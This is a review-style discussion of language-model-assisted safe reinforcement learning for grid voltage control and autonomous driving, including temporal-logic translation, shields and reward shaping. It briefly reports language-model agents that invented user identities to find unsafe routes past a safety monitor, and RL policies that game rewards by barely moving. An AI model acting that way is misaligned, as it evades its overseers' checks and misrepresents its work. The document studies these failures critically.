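Language models are better suited to power networks than to cars, because some decisions about a power network can wait for hours. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) combines a language model's reasoning with safety-constrained learning to choose how a grid's lines connect. In *Two-Stage Active Distribution Network Voltage Control via LLM-RL Collaboration*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2026) go further and let the language model itself set some of the network's equipment.

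The problem arises in local networks with many solar panels, whose changing output pushes the voltage up and down. The operator has to keep the voltage at every point within 5% of its reference value, and as close to that value as possible. A transformer with 11 settings can move the whole network's voltage by up to 3% either way, and capacitors can raise it in one region. Both are slow mechanical devices that the operator schedules a day ahead. The electronic inverters that connect solar panels to the network can also adjust the voltage, almost at once.

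Yang and colleagues identify four reasons why reinforcement learning struggles with the day-ahead schedule. First, the available information is coarse and mixed, consisting of written reports and hourly forecasts for whole regions. Second, the operating rules are in prose. Third, operators sometimes issue one-off instructions in ordinary language, such as for a fault or maintenance, and a trained policy cannot read them. Fourth, a reward is a single number, which gives the agent little information about how to improve. Any engineer knows to raise the transformer setting when the voltage is low, but the agent has to discover this by trial and error.

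They therefore divide the work. A general-purpose language model, Qwen-Plus, schedules the transformer and capacitors for the next day, and a policy trained with PPO sets the inverters every 15 minutes. The model's prompt describes the network and the rules, and asks it to work through the forecast before it settles on a schedule. The prompt also includes one past day from a stored collection, with that day's forecast, schedule and resulting voltages. The system picks the most similar day by calculating

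similarity = (cosine similarity of the two hourly forecasts) × (smaller daily total ÷ larger daily total)

The cosine similarity compares the shapes of the two days. If they have the same shape but totals of 80 and 100, the overall similarity is 1 × 0.8 = 0.8.

During training, a simulator runs the schedule and returns the day's total reward and each region's average voltage in each hour. The model uses these results to revise its schedule three times, and the system keeps the best of the four versions. If no stored day has a similarity of at least 0.7 to the new day, the system adds the new day to the collection. Otherwise, the new day replaces the similar stored day only if it earned a higher reward. A weakness of this rule is that a day may earn more because the weather was easier, not because the schedule was better. The language model itself does not change, and everything it "learns"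 is in the stored examples, which the team freezes before operation. In operation, the model produces each schedule within minutes, without revisions.

A separate program checks every schedule before use. It extracts the switching times and settings from the model's answer and checks them against two rules: a limit of four transformer changes a day and the permitted hours for the capacitors. If the schedule breaks either rule, the program discards it and asks the model for another in a new conversation. Compliance therefore does not depend on the model interpreting the rules correctly. But someone had to code both rules into the program, which is the work the language model was supposed to save. The program would not check compliance with an operator's one-off instruction, and Yang and colleagues report no test of such instructions.

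The inverter policy trained first with random transformer and capacitor settings, so that it could cope with any schedule, and then with the language model's schedules. For comparison, a second reinforcement learning agent learned to do the day-ahead scheduling. That agent lost reward for breaking a rule, and a mask blocked further switching once the equipment reached its limit. The table gives averages over 75 simulated test days on two standard networks. A bus is a connection point in a network.

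| Controller | 33 buses: deviation from reference | 33 buses: outside limits | 141 buses: deviation from reference | 141 buses: outside limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 2.50% | 10.7% | 2.16% | 3.74% |
| Reinforcement learning for all equipment | 2.06% | 3.24% | 2.30% | 2.89% |
| Language model's schedule only | 1.69% | 1.21% | 1.21% | 0.14% |
| Learned inverter policy only | 1.14% | 0.037% | 1.21% | 1.46% |
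| Language model and learned policy | 0.82% | 0.0026% | 0.84% | 0.016% |
| The same, without revisions | 0.86% | 0.0061% | 1.00% | 0.047% |

The combined system did best on every measure. On the smaller network, its violation rate amounts to about six readings out of some 230,000. Pure reinforcement learning had over a thousand times as many violations, but it was a weak baseline. It did far worse than leaving the slow equipment alone and using only the inverters, and Yang and colleagues saw no obvious improvement during its training. Compared with the inverters alone, which are a fairer baseline, adding the language model's schedule cut violations by a factor of 14 on the smaller network and 92 on the larger one.

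Even this does not show that the schedule had to come from a language model. Yang and colleagues report that the model lowers the transformer setting when solar output is high and switches on the capacitors when demand peaks. A few lines of code could do the same, and a conventional optimiser working from the forecasts might too, but the team tested neither. The learned half of the system also mattered a great deal, since violations on the smaller network rose from 0.0026% to 1.26% without the training on random settings.

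The two day-ahead schedulers also learned from different information. The language model received hourly voltages for each region, an example from a similar day and three chances to revise, while the reinforcement learning agent received one number. Yang and colleagues rightly count the ability to use richer feedback as an advantage of language models, but we cannot tell how much of the gain came from the model's prior knowledge and how much from the extra feedback. The experiments used only three random seeds, and every test was a simulation in which forecast errors were random noise of 5%. Real forecasts can be wrong in more systematic ways, such as when clouds arrive three hours early.

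### Teaching a car before it drives

Driving leaves no time to wait for a language model to respond, so Azarafza and colleagues use only outputs generated in advance. They asked Claude for driving rules and received more than a thousand, of which about 100 were usable in the simulator CARLA. One rule slows the car in heavy rain, and another slows it where it cannot see cross traffic. The rules are part of a safety component that can override the learned policy. Separately, GPT-5.2 reviewed summaries of how the policy steered through bends and recommended changes to its reward. A person approved these changes before each round of retraining.

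The first round of advice added penalties so large that they outweighed the rest of the reward, and the policy no longer completed any routes. After three rounds, the median lane error over the last 200 training episodes was 0.063, compared with 0.078 for the original reward, and the car spent more time driving through bends. The team reported no collision figures and did not test the system without Claude's rules, so the experiment provides no evidence that the rules made driving safer.

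Huang and colleagues' experiments say more about what a model contributes. During training, their system scores each scene in two ways. CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a text, compares a view from above with two fixed phrases, one describing a clear road and the other a collision between two cars. Meanwhile, a small detector looks for people, bicycles, motorcycles and animals in the view from the front camera. If it finds any, a vision-language model examines the last few frames and writes a description, such as "a pedestrian is crossing the road ahead". The second score is

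½ × (match with "the road is clear…") − ½ × (match with the new description)

The formula subtracts the match with whatever the model writes, so even an accurate description of a harmless pedestrian lowers the score.

The system adds the two scores and converts the total into a target speed:

target speed = maximum speed × (total + 0.1)/0.3

with the total limited to between −0.1 and 0.2. At a total of 0.05, the agent earns the most by driving at half the maximum speed. At −0.1 it should stop. The reward also depends on keeping to the lane, and a collision brings a large penalty. After training, the team removes the detector, CLIP and the vision-language model, and the policy drives alone.

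The team trained the policy in one of CARLA's towns and tested it there on ten new routes with three random seeds, or 30 trips in all. VLM-RL, the group's earlier method, is the best comparison for isolating the effect of the live descriptions because it uses only the fixed phrases. The table also includes a reward written by hand and one that a language model wrote as code.

| Source of the reward | Trips completed | Collisions per trip | Average speed at impact |
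|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand (Chen-SAC) | 50% | 0.50 | 16.0 km/h |
| Code from a language model (Revolve) | 40% | 0.60 | 10.3 km/h |
| Fixed phrases (VLM-RL) | 40% | 0.10 | 10.1 km/h |
| Fixed phrases and live descriptions (DriveVLM-RL) | 57% | 0.20 | 1.75 km/h |

Runs with live descriptions completed five more trips out of 30 but also had three more collisions. The most striking result, the low impact speed, is less reliable than it looks because it depends on only three seeds. Their average is 1.75 km/h with a standard deviation of 3.02 km/h, which is possible only if two seeds were close to zero and the third was about 5 km/h. A seed with no collisions may have been counted as zero.

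Other tests changed the vision-language model's size or which frames it described, with a single training run for each variant. When the model described every frame instead of only those with a person, cyclist or animal in view, completed trips fell from 57% to 30%. Huang and colleagues attribute this partly to false alarms on empty roads, such as a warning that a vehicle might suddenly appear. The system completed 43% of trips with a 2-billion-parameter model instead of the 4-billion-parameter one, and 60% with an 8-billion-parameter model. These results suggest that the quality of the descriptions matters, but the main system's success rate had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across seeds.

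Huang and colleagues also hoped a policy could learn what is dangerous without crashing. To test this, they removed the collision penalty and let episodes continue after the car hit a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. Their system averaged 476 such collisions during training, compared with 608 for the fixed phrases alone. The descriptions may have helped, although the count varied widely between seeds. With this many collisions, the agent would still have to be trained in a simulator.

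In four towns where the policy had not trained, it completed only 5.8% of trips on average, compared with 6.8% for the fixed phrases and 14.3% for ChatScene-PPO, which uses a hand-written reward for smooth driving. It crashed at lower speeds than the other two. In the new towns, the policy could use only what it had learned from the language model's comments on a single town, not the broad knowledge that advocates value in such models.

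## The case for having language models propose and formal checks decide

In Yang and colleagues' voltage controller, a language model drafts the schedule and a separate program decides whether it takes effect. Some researchers would divide the work this way wherever safety matters. The language model would draft rules or actions, drawing on what people have written about icy roads, fragile furniture or children near traffic, and a solver, a simulator or a person would decide which ones the machine uses.

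Language models and formal checks can cover each other's weaknesses. A shield can enforce a rule on every action, but someone must first write the rule in temporal logic, which few nurses or grid operators can do. A language model can write the rule, but its own actions aren't guaranteed to follow it. If the model only drafts the rule, its slowness hardly matters, because it runs once per instruction and the shield then works without it. An engineer can read a one-line formula before accepting it, which is impossible with a policy's weights. If a draft fails the check, it is rejected before it can cause an accident, and the model tries again. A better model can also replace the old one without changes to the shield.

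### From a sentence to a blocked action

Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, give the example of a robot told to visit street 5 and never enter parking lot 2. In linear temporal logic, F means "eventually", G means "always", ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". The instruction becomes:

F street5 ∧ G ¬lot2

The names street5 and lot2 are propositions, which are either true or false at each moment. The robot can't use them until someone links them to its sensors. A labelling function does this by listing, for every state of the system, the propositions that hold in it. Here, lot2 could hold whenever the robot's estimated position lies inside the lot's outline on a map. If the map is wrong, the robot will obey the rule in the wrong place.

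A solver then checks whether any behaviour could satisfy both the new formula and the rules already in force. Suppose an earlier instruction was to collect a parcel from lot 2, written F lot2. No behaviour satisfies both this and the new formula, so the solver reports which formulas conflict.

This step can also expose bad translations. In *LTLGUARD*, Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026) gave their translation tool three rules: every request must be granted, no request shall be granted, and some request will be made. The tool translated the second as "no request is ever made", and the solver found that this contradicted the third. With two other wordings of the second rule, one version of the tool translated each rule correctly but joined them with "or" instead of "and". This made the combined formula consistent and hid a real conflict. The solver checks only the formulas. If the only road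 to street 5 runs through lot 2, it finds no contradiction in the rules, and the problem appears only when engineers combine them with a map.

Finally, software turns G ¬lot2 into a shield that blocks any action after which the robot might be unable to stay out of the lot. F street5 has no deadline for a shield to enforce, so the policy still has to get the robot to the street.

The first step, translating the English requirement into logic, is the hardest. Andresel and colleagues' tool translated "The system shall eventually reach a safe state" as F safe, but the reference answer was GF safe. A machine that reaches a safe state after one minute, leaves it after two and never returns satisfies F safe. It violates GF safe, which requires that a safe state always lies ahead. Neither formula requires the machine to eventually stay safe, as FG safe does. The English sentence fits F safe most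 closely, but a safety engineer might have meant any of the three.

Ordinary grammar causes similar trouble. "Whenever the radar and the camera do not work, stop" could mean that the car should stop if either fails, or only if both do. Andresel and colleagues found that their tool's reading of a sentence of this form depended on the examples it added to the prompt. The tool produced the first reading when the prompt included a near-identical example with that reading, and the second when it didn't. A company could use such examples to set its own conventions, but a badly chosen one would make the tool misread every similar rule.

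### Valid formulas with the wrong meaning

Researchers test a translation by checking whether it is a valid formula and whether it is logically equivalent to a reference written or approved by people. Scores on the first test are now close to perfect, but they poorly predict scores on the second.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) surveys 38 studies and concludes that specification is the bottleneck. Its main figures come from a benchmark for translating tasks into a formal planning language. GPT-4o's output was valid 96.1% of the time but correct only 24.8% of the time, and the best fine-tuned model's output was correct 34.2% of the time. GPT-4o is now an old model, and the survey rates the certainty of the evidence for seven of its nine main claims as very low.

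In *NeuroNL2LTL*, Quansah and Bonnah (2026) worked with more than 200,000 requirements from 13 fields, including aerospace and medical devices. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model and rewarded it when a solver accepted its formulas. LTLGuard also uses small models, which an organisation can run on its own computers. It retrieves similar translated examples and allows only output that follows the logic's grammar.

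Schön and colleagues' translator answers multiple-choice questions instead of generating text. For example, it chooses whether the robot must avoid a place and which one, and a fixed program assembles the formula from the answers. For nested rules, it builds the formula one level at a time. Every output is therefore valid. For simple commands, the translator needs only about a second on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer.

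| Translator | Test | Valid syntax | Correct meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, in Dantas and colleagues | Planning tasks | 96.1% | 24.8% |
| Quansah and Bonnah | Requirements from 13 fields | 93.7% | 27.8% |
| Andresel and colleagues, best version | 70 common requirements | 97.1% | 78.6% |
| The same | 36 hard sentences, no overlapping examples | 97.2% | 50.0% |
| Schön and colleagues | Robot errands | 100% | 80.0% |
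| The same | Nested rules of unfamiliar shape | 100% | 66.3% |
| The same | Commands to a mine rover | 100% | 95.4% |

The tests differ too much in difficulty for a ranking, but the gap between the last two columns appears in all of them. Enforcing the grammar can widen this gap. With LTLGuard's largest model, putting the grammar in the prompt and forcing the output to follow it raised validity from 95.7% to 97.1% but lowered correctness from 68.5% to 50.0%. Adding retrieved examples then raised correctness to 75.7%. These examples also inflated the score on the 36 hard sentences, because 15 of those sentences matched stored examples in structure. The score was 75.0% with the matching examples included and 50.0% without them.

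The newest large models do better. On the three tests from Schön and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 was correct 91.0%, 74.0% and 97.2% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 88.5%, 73.3% and 96.2%. Translation is therefore quite reliable for short commands in a familiar setting, but about a quarter of the nested rules still come out wrong. Errors also accumulate across rules. If they are independent, a set of 20 rules has a 57% chance of being entirely correct at 97.2% accuracy, and only a 15% chance at 91.0%.

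### Instructions for robots, manoeuvres for cars

Some designers give up some of temporal logic's expressiveness to make translation easier. Feng, Zhang and Bansal (2025), in *From Words to Safety*, built a filter for a mobile robot that accepts instructions such as "Don't go under the standing desk". GPT-4o turns each instruction into a form with five fields: the type of constraint, the object, a buffer distance, and limits on speed and turning. A person can check the form quickly, but it has no field for a condition such as "until the door opens".

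A vision system finds the object in the robot's camera images and marks its position on a map. The filter then simulates 50 possible control sequences, scores each by its smallest safety margin, refines the best one and repeats the process. If the robot's intended motion leaves too little margin, the filter either switches to the safest sequence it has found or looks for a safe action close to the intended one. This takes 2 to 10 milliseconds and doesn't involve GPT-4o.

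In simulated homes and gardens, the robot obeyed every instruction in four of six categories and 93% in the other two. With a filter that only avoided obstacles, it obeyed between 0% and 80% across categories. That filter never received the instructions, so the comparison shows the value of having the rule, which an engineer could also have entered by hand. GPT-4o's contribution is clearest with vague warnings such as "Fruits can fall from the trees", from which it had to infer that the robot should keep clear. The robot respected both vague warnings in every trial but reached its goal in only 60% of trials because it ran out of time in the rest.

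The filter is not a fully formal check. It samples a limited number of futures over a short horizon, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee a safe action at every later step. The simulations also assumed perfect sensors. The team tested a real robot in only one office, where it avoided the desk despite noisy depth measurements.

*LA-RL* has a language model propose manoeuvres rather than rules, which avoids translation errors. The model reads a description of the traffic and chooses between changing left, changing right and staying in lane. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model's last layer. Because the model has only 135 million parameters, each decision takes about 0.03 seconds, fast enough for driving. A planner then computes the steering and acceleration for the next two seconds, using barrier constraints that engineers wrote by hand. One constraint keeps the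 gap to the car ahead above a fixed distance plus an amount proportional to speed.

In one-minute drives on a simulated three-lane road, the system succeeded in 100% of runs in light traffic, 98% in medium traffic and 84% in dense traffic. The best results from six other methods were 94%, 24% and 7%, though the method that reached 94% hardly ever changed lanes. The ablations varied the reward and the planner but kept the language model, so they don't show how much it contributed.

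One reason for the 16% failure rate in dense traffic, despite the barrier constraints, is that the planner can violate a constraint, incurring a penalty, when it finds no plan that satisfies all of them. This flexibility seems to help. When the team reduced it, success in a four-lane test fell from 97.5% to 90.0%, where a run counts as a failure if the car crashes or the planner finds no solution. But it also makes the check soft guidance in the situations where a hard limit would matter most.

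A check is also of little use if the language model proposes no acceptable action. In one study that Dantas and colleagues review, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions by language-model agents handling customer transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they invented user identities or found other unsafe routes. Agent-C, which Dantas and colleagues also review, makes the model generate a permitted action in place of a forbidden one. With GPT-5, this raised compliance from 83.7% to 100% and the task score from 66.1% to 70.6%.

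### A wrong rule, enforced exactly

A checker enforces the specification it receives, so it will enforce a mistranslated rule just as faithfully as a correct one. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, give an example with placeholders, which an alarm and a door can fill. Suppose the intended rule is that whenever the alarm sounds, the door must stay locked from 3 to 12 seconds afterwards:

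G (alarm → G[3,12] locked)

The model instead wrote:

G[3,12] (alarm → locked)

The translated rule requires the door to be locked whenever the alarm is sounding, but only from 3 to 12 seconds after the system starts. If the alarm sounds at second 20, the intended rule requires the door to be locked from second 23 to 32, but the translated rule requires nothing. A shield built from it would let the door open and record no violation. Dantas and colleagues call this false assurance, and it can be worse than having no shield if engineers relax other precautions because of it.

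A solver would accept the wrong formula because it is neither contradictory nor trivially true. Most translation errors are like this. In Quansah and Bonnah's tests, 8.7% of incorrect outputs were not valid formulas, 12.3% were contradictions and 7.4% were always true. Automatic checks caught these but missed the other 71.6%. The system's overall pass rate of 86.2% implies that the checks missed even more, about 81%. In a sample of 100 undetected errors, the most common fault was an operator that covered the wrong part of the formula, as in the door example.

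One way advocates look for these errors is back-translation, in which a second language model translates the formula back into English and a third compares the result with the original sentence. For the incorrect version of the door rule, the second model produced a requirement that applies "between 3 and 12 time units from now". The third model gave it 40 out of 100 for timing and an average of 68 over four criteria, compared with about 95 for a correct translation of another rule.

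Back-translation is much less decisive when tested across many sentences. Given a right and a wrong translation of a rule with time limits, the method ranks the wrong one as more suspicious 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The judge also scores 63% when it assesses the translation directly, without back-translation. On a second logic, which describes the positions of objects, the figures are 87% with back-translation and 89% without it. Back-translation therefore adds little to the judge's accuracy on either task, although it gives a person a sentence to read.

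### Declining to translate

SCP-NL2TL uses these imperfect signals to decide when to withhold a formula. Besides back-translation, it collects five translations of the same sentence and measures how many are equivalent. For timed rules, 78% of the inconsistent translations were wrong, but so were 37.5% of the consistent ones, so disagreement is better evidence of an error than agreement is of correctness. The system averages the two signals into a suspicion score from 0 to 1 and accepts a formula if its score is at or below a threshold. Averaging raises the 63% to 71%.

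To set the threshold, engineers need n translations that they already know to be right or wrong, and a risk budget α. They choose the highest threshold for which

(wrong translations accepted + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

With 200 known translations and a budget of 10%, the threshold may let through at most 19 wrong ones. If no threshold meets the condition, the system declines every instruction. This happened with the simplest timed rules at a budget of 5%.

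The method, called conformal risk control, guarantees that on average at most a share α of all instructions will be both accepted and wrong. The guarantee holds however the language model works, as long as the new instructions come from the same distribution as the known ones.

Declined instructions count as successes under the bound, so an operator who sees only the accepted rules should not assume that an error budget of 10% means 90% of them are right. GPT-5.2 mistranslated 48% of instructions in these experiments. With a 10% budget, the system accepted 34.7% of the instructions with time limits, so the bound allows up to 29% of the accepted formulas to be wrong (0.10/0.347). With a more accurate translator for the logic of object positions, it accepted 88.9%, which lowers the limit to 11%.

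The guarantee also weakens when the instructions change. Wang and colleagues set the threshold on rules of one difficulty and tested it on rules of another. In all six combinations, the share of instructions that were accepted but translated wrongly exceeded the 10% limit, reaching 15.1% in the worst case. Screening out unfamiliar sentences first brought four of the six back within the limit, but it withheld up to 40% of instructions, including many that the system would have translated correctly.

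A score based on the sentence alone cannot resolve a real ambiguity. In the benchmarks, 114 sentences appear with conflicting reference formulas, so any translation of one of them disagrees with at least one reference.

### Asking the person who gave the instruction

Only the person who gave an ambiguous instruction can settle what it meant, but that person may not read temporal logic. The system can instead show them examples of behaviour that some candidate formulas allow and others forbid. For "eventually reach a safe state", it could describe a machine that becomes safe once and then runs dangerously forever, and ask whether that is acceptable. If it is not, the formula F safe is wrong. This method can only reveal differences that the chosen examples cover. Andresel and colleagues describe a tool called LLMon that works this way, but they give no figures for how many errors it catches.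 The nearest evidence is the earlier result from PROCO, where testing the language model's cost function on known states improved safety.

The evidence for direct correction is better. With nl2spec, a 2023 tool that splits a translation into parts for the user to edit, corrections raised accuracy on the 36 hard sentences from 44.4% to 86.1% with the model Codex, and from 33.3% to 58.3% with GPT-3.5. Even with Codex, about one sentence in seven was still wrong after correction. A system can also ask for help only when it needs it. Feng and colleagues had GPT-4o translate 12 instructions five times each. It produced the correct form in 52 of the 60 attempts and asked for clarification in the other eight.

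In *LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-in-the-Loop Calibration* (Tu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an expert corrects a language model's judgements instead of its translations. The learned policy sets the output and voltage of a power network's generators every hour. During training, the model DeepSeek-V3.2 periodically scores the results against operating rules in ordinary language, and the system adds the score to a reward based on cost and physical limits. The expert reviews recent scores when violations are severe or repeated, when scores stay low, or when a score doesn't match what happened on the network, and can then change the score or rewrite the scoring instructions. In one example, the language model had underestimated how serious a violation was, which would have taught the policy to tolerate it.

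The table shows results on two standard test networks. The violation rate is the share of limits on lines, voltages and generators that the system broke, and cost is in the simulator's units.

| Training | 30 buses: violations | 30 buses: cost | 118 buses: violations | 118 buses: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical reward only | 7.41% | 577 | 9.61% | 212,000 |
| With language model's scores | 4.26% | 555 | 9.33% | 142,000 |
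| With scores and expert corrections | 2.53% | 613 | 8.29% | 178,000 |

On the smaller network, the expert's corrections removed about 40% of the violations that remained with the language model alone, while costs rose by 10%. On the larger one, they removed 11% and costs rose by 25%. Tu and colleagues used one random seed and ten test days, and didn't test an expert working without the language model, who might have achieved as much by adjusting the reward directly. After training, the policy runs without the language model, the expert's review or any check that could block an action, and even the best version broke 8% of the limits on the larger network.

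## Do the reported safety gains come from knowledge or from caution?

Most experiments so far train one policy with added knowledge and another without it, then count collisions or broken limits. A car that never moves would get a perfect score on this count. If a language model's advice lowers the collision rate, the policy may have learned which situations are dangerous, or it may only have learned to drive slowly. The difference matters because engineers can make a car drive slowly by setting a speed limit, without a language model.

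### When barely moving looks safe

A reward that only penalises collisions tends to produce a car that hardly moves. *DriveMind* (2025) reports that two algorithms trained on such a reward settled at speeds near zero. Rewards based on verbal descriptions can have the same effect. Huang and colleagues tested LORD, which derives its reward from descriptions of dangerous states. The car's collision rate was only 6.3%, but it travelled an average of only 111 m per episode, and they concluded that it avoided collisions by moving very little.

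Combining safety and progress in a single score does not always help. The driving score used with the simulator CARLA multiplies the percentage of the route that a car completes by a penalty factor, which starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction. Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, showed that on long routes this formula rewards stopping early. If x is the completed share of a route of L kilometres, and each kilometre multiplies the penalty factor by I on average, the expected score is about

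100 · x · I^(xL)

This is highest at x = −1/(L ln I). For their own system, I was about 0.43 and L about 10.3 km, so the best stopping point was 1.2 km, or 11.5% of the route. When they made the car stop after 1.5 km, its score rose from 0.96 to 5.10, while route completion fell from 69% to 11%. *SimLingo* (2025) also stopped the car early in its entry to the public leaderboard. Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed replacing I^(xL) with I, which makes the score grow in proportion to the distance driven. According to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026), a later version of the leaderboard changed its penalty to encourage cars to finish.

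### Two language models on a simulated motorway

Anvar and colleagues' study of highway driving is unusually informative because it reports speed and collisions separately. Their agent observes its own speed and the time to collision in the left, current and right lanes. It can change lanes, hold its speed, accelerate or slow down. After each action in training, a small language model (Gemma3-12B or Qwen3-14B) scores it from 0 to 10. The model's prompt gives priority to avoiding collisions, then to keeping to about 30 m/s if that is safe. The finished policy drives without the language model.

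The team divided the score by 10 to get s, and combined it with the simulator's reward R, which also lies between 0 and 1. They tried three formulas:

- dense: R + s
- averaged: ½R + ½s
- centred: R + (s − ½), rescaled to lie between 0 and 1

Each policy ran for 100 test episodes on each of three simulated roads. The table shows the results on the "highway" road, with the learned policies trained for 50,000 steps. A speed score of 0 means an average of 20 m/s or less, and 1 means 30 m/s or more.

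| Driver | Collision-free episodes | Speed score | Lane changes per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy, no language model | 89% | 0.68 | 4.47 |
| Gemma3-12B driving by itself | 91% | 0.07 | 0 |
| Qwen3-14B driving by itself | 87% | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Learned with Gemma3-12B, dense | 95% | 0.23 | 2.45 |
| Learned with Gemma3-12B, averaged | 99% | 0.26 | 1.15 |
| Learned with Gemma3-12B, centred | 97% | 0.22 | 0.68 |
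| Learned with Qwen3-14B, dense | 91% | 0.32 | 2.07 |
| Learned with Qwen3-14B, averaged | 57% | 0.78 | 7.83 |
| Learned with Qwen3-14B, centred | 80% | 0.70 | 8.22 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning avoided collisions in 89% of episodes, at an average speed of 26.8 m/s. Using averaged scores from Gemma3-12B raised the collision-free rate to 99% but lowered the average speed to 22.6 m/s. With averaged scores from Qwen3-14B, the car averaged 27.8 m/s and avoided collisions in only 57% of episodes. Every policy with a higher collision-free rate than ordinary reinforcement learning was also much slower.

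The fairest comparison is between policies that drive at about the same speed. On all three roads, the policy trained with centred scores from Qwen3-14B is the closest in speed to the ordinary policy after 50,000 steps. Its collision-free share was 80% on "highway", against 89% for the ordinary policy. Both policies had 79% on "highway-fast", and on "merge" the figures were 74% and 73%. So at similar speeds, the language model's scores did not visibly improve safety. Training with Gemma3-12B's scores never produced a fast policy, so those scores cannot be tested this way.

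Slow driving also has an advantage in this simulator that it would not have on a real motorway. *BXRL* (2026), which uses a copy of the same environment, reports that the fifty other vehicles all start ahead of the agent, so a slow car lets them pull away and then has an empty road. Anvar and colleagues acknowledge that this may exaggerate the benefit of caution. The empty road probably matters more than the shorter distance driven, because the car trained with Gemma3-12B drove only about 16% less distance per minute, far too little to explain a fall in collisions from 11% to 1%.

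The language models were cautious even when their instructions didn't require it. In one test, the car was travelling at 25 m/s with six seconds to the vehicle ahead. The prompt allowed acceleration above three seconds, but both models held their speed. When they scored actions for the learning agent, they had even less information. The scoring prompt gave only the action, the speed and the time to collision in the current lane, with nothing about the neighbouring lanes, so neither model could tell when overtaking would have been better than braking.

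The results also vary more than the reward formulas can explain. The centred reward runs from −0.5 to 1.5 before rescaling, and rescaling turns it into (R + s)/2, which is the averaged reward. The dense reward is twice that. Doubling every reward doesn't change which policy is best, so all three formulas give the agent the same goal. Yet with Qwen3-14B, the collision-free share was 91% for the dense reward and 57% and 80% for the other two. Doubling the reward can affect how a neural network learns, but it cannot explain the 23-point gap between the averaged and centred versions. Unless the code differs from the published formulas, that gap is variation between training runs, and it is more than twice the 10-point gain from Gemma3-12B. The paper gives only one training seed, 42. A hundred test drives measure one trained policy fairly well, but they don't show how another training run would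 turn out.

### How an added score can reverse a preference

Suppose that driving fast earns 0.9 per step from the simulator and driving slowly earns 0.5. The language model gives the fast action a score of 0.5 and the slow one 1.0. The totals are 1.4 and 1.5, so the agent now earns more by driving slowly. Averaging the two rewards instead gives 0.70 and 0.75, so slow driving still earns more. More experience will not correct this, because the agent is learning from the combined reward. The score is not potential-based, so the shaping theorem does not guarantee that the original preference for driving fast is preserved.

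In practice, a smaller difference in scores is enough. With the weights *BXRL* gives for this simulator, driving at top speed earns only about 0.27 more per step than driving at the lowest speed, once the reward is scaled to between 0 and 1. A language model that scores slow driving three points out of ten higher cancels that advantage.

A fall in collisions could reflect either knowledge or caution. If the model penalizes fast driving only when the gap ahead is short, the agent can learn to slow down in traffic and speed up on an open road. If it penalizes fast driving everywhere, the agent just slows down. Collisions fall in both cases, so you can't tell them apart from the collision rate alone.

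A score can even make an agent careful without containing any information. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) describes a survival bias, in which rewards that are always positive encourage an agent to prolong the episode. A crash ends the episode in the highway simulator, so the agent forfeits every later reward. Take the same two ways of driving on an endless road, and say that slow driving never causes a crash while fast driving causes one with probability p at each step. With the discount factor of 0.98 that Anvar and colleagues used, and no extra penalty for crashing, the two returns are

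slow: 0.5/(1 − 0.98) = 25

fast: 0.9/(1 − 0.98(1 − p))

Fast driving is the better choice as long as p is below 1.6%. Adding 0.5 to the reward at every step, regardless of the action, lowers that threshold to 0.8%, so the agent accepts only half as much risk. *Adversarial Agent Behavior Learning in Autonomous Driving Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports something similar in practice. The car at first earned a reward for every second it kept moving, and it learned to avoid collisions but became too conservative.

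### Pictures of danger in light and heavy traffic

Tetteh and Fleming looked for this problem in their own method. In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026), they used the image-text network CLIP to compare views of the road with four sentences about safe driving and four about danger, such as "the car is about to crash into another vehicle". A good match with the safe sentences adds a small bonus to the reward. A gate shrinks this bonus when the view matches the safe and dangerous sentences about equally well. The method also uses the average match with the dangerous sentences to update the multiplier that sets the penalty for unsafe events.

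The experiments compared this method with the same algorithm without CLIP, mainly in the driving simulator MetaDrive, whose harder settings have both denser traffic and larger maps. In the fourth test, Bullet, a car has to reach a goal among obstacles. An episode counts as a catastrophe if its cost is more than four times the budget of 25.

| Setting | Training runs per method | Catastrophes without CLIP | Catastrophes with CLIP | 95% interval for the change, in points |
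|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive Easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% | +5.3 to +35.3 |
| MetaDrive Medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% | −8.8 to +14.0 |
| MetaDrive Hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% | −21.8 to −3.2 |
| Bullet | 6 | 13.2% | 12.7% | −3.1 to +1.9 |

Tetteh and Fleming regard the direction of CLIP's effect on Hard as detectable and its size as imprecise, which seems right. The interval for the improvement excludes zero, and nine of the ten seeds had fewer catastrophes with CLIP. But a second set of five runs with the same effective settings had a catastrophe rate of 27.6%, compared with 19.4% in the first ten. That is only four points lower than the rate without CLIP. Pooling all 15 runs gives 22.1%.

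Some of the improvement probably comes from cars that hardly drove. On Hard, 28.6% of episodes with CLIP had no cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% of those without it. Most of these passive episodes came from two of the ten training runs. If we exclude them, the catastrophe rates become 27.2% with CLIP and 33.3% without, and the gap shrinks from 12 points to about 6. This adjustment is rough because it removes only safe episodes, and far more of them from the CLIP group. The average return improved from −653 to −468, but return and cost were almost perfectly negatively correlated across the 36 trained policies (−0.995), so the higher return adds little independent evidence of progress.

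Caution does not explain everything, however. On Easy, catastrophes more than doubled with CLIP, all three seeds got worse, and the average return dropped from −307 to −845. If CLIP only made the cars drive more cautiously, catastrophes should have fallen there too. Tetteh and Fleming have not found the cause. Three runs per method are also too few for an exact test to reach the usual 5% significance level.

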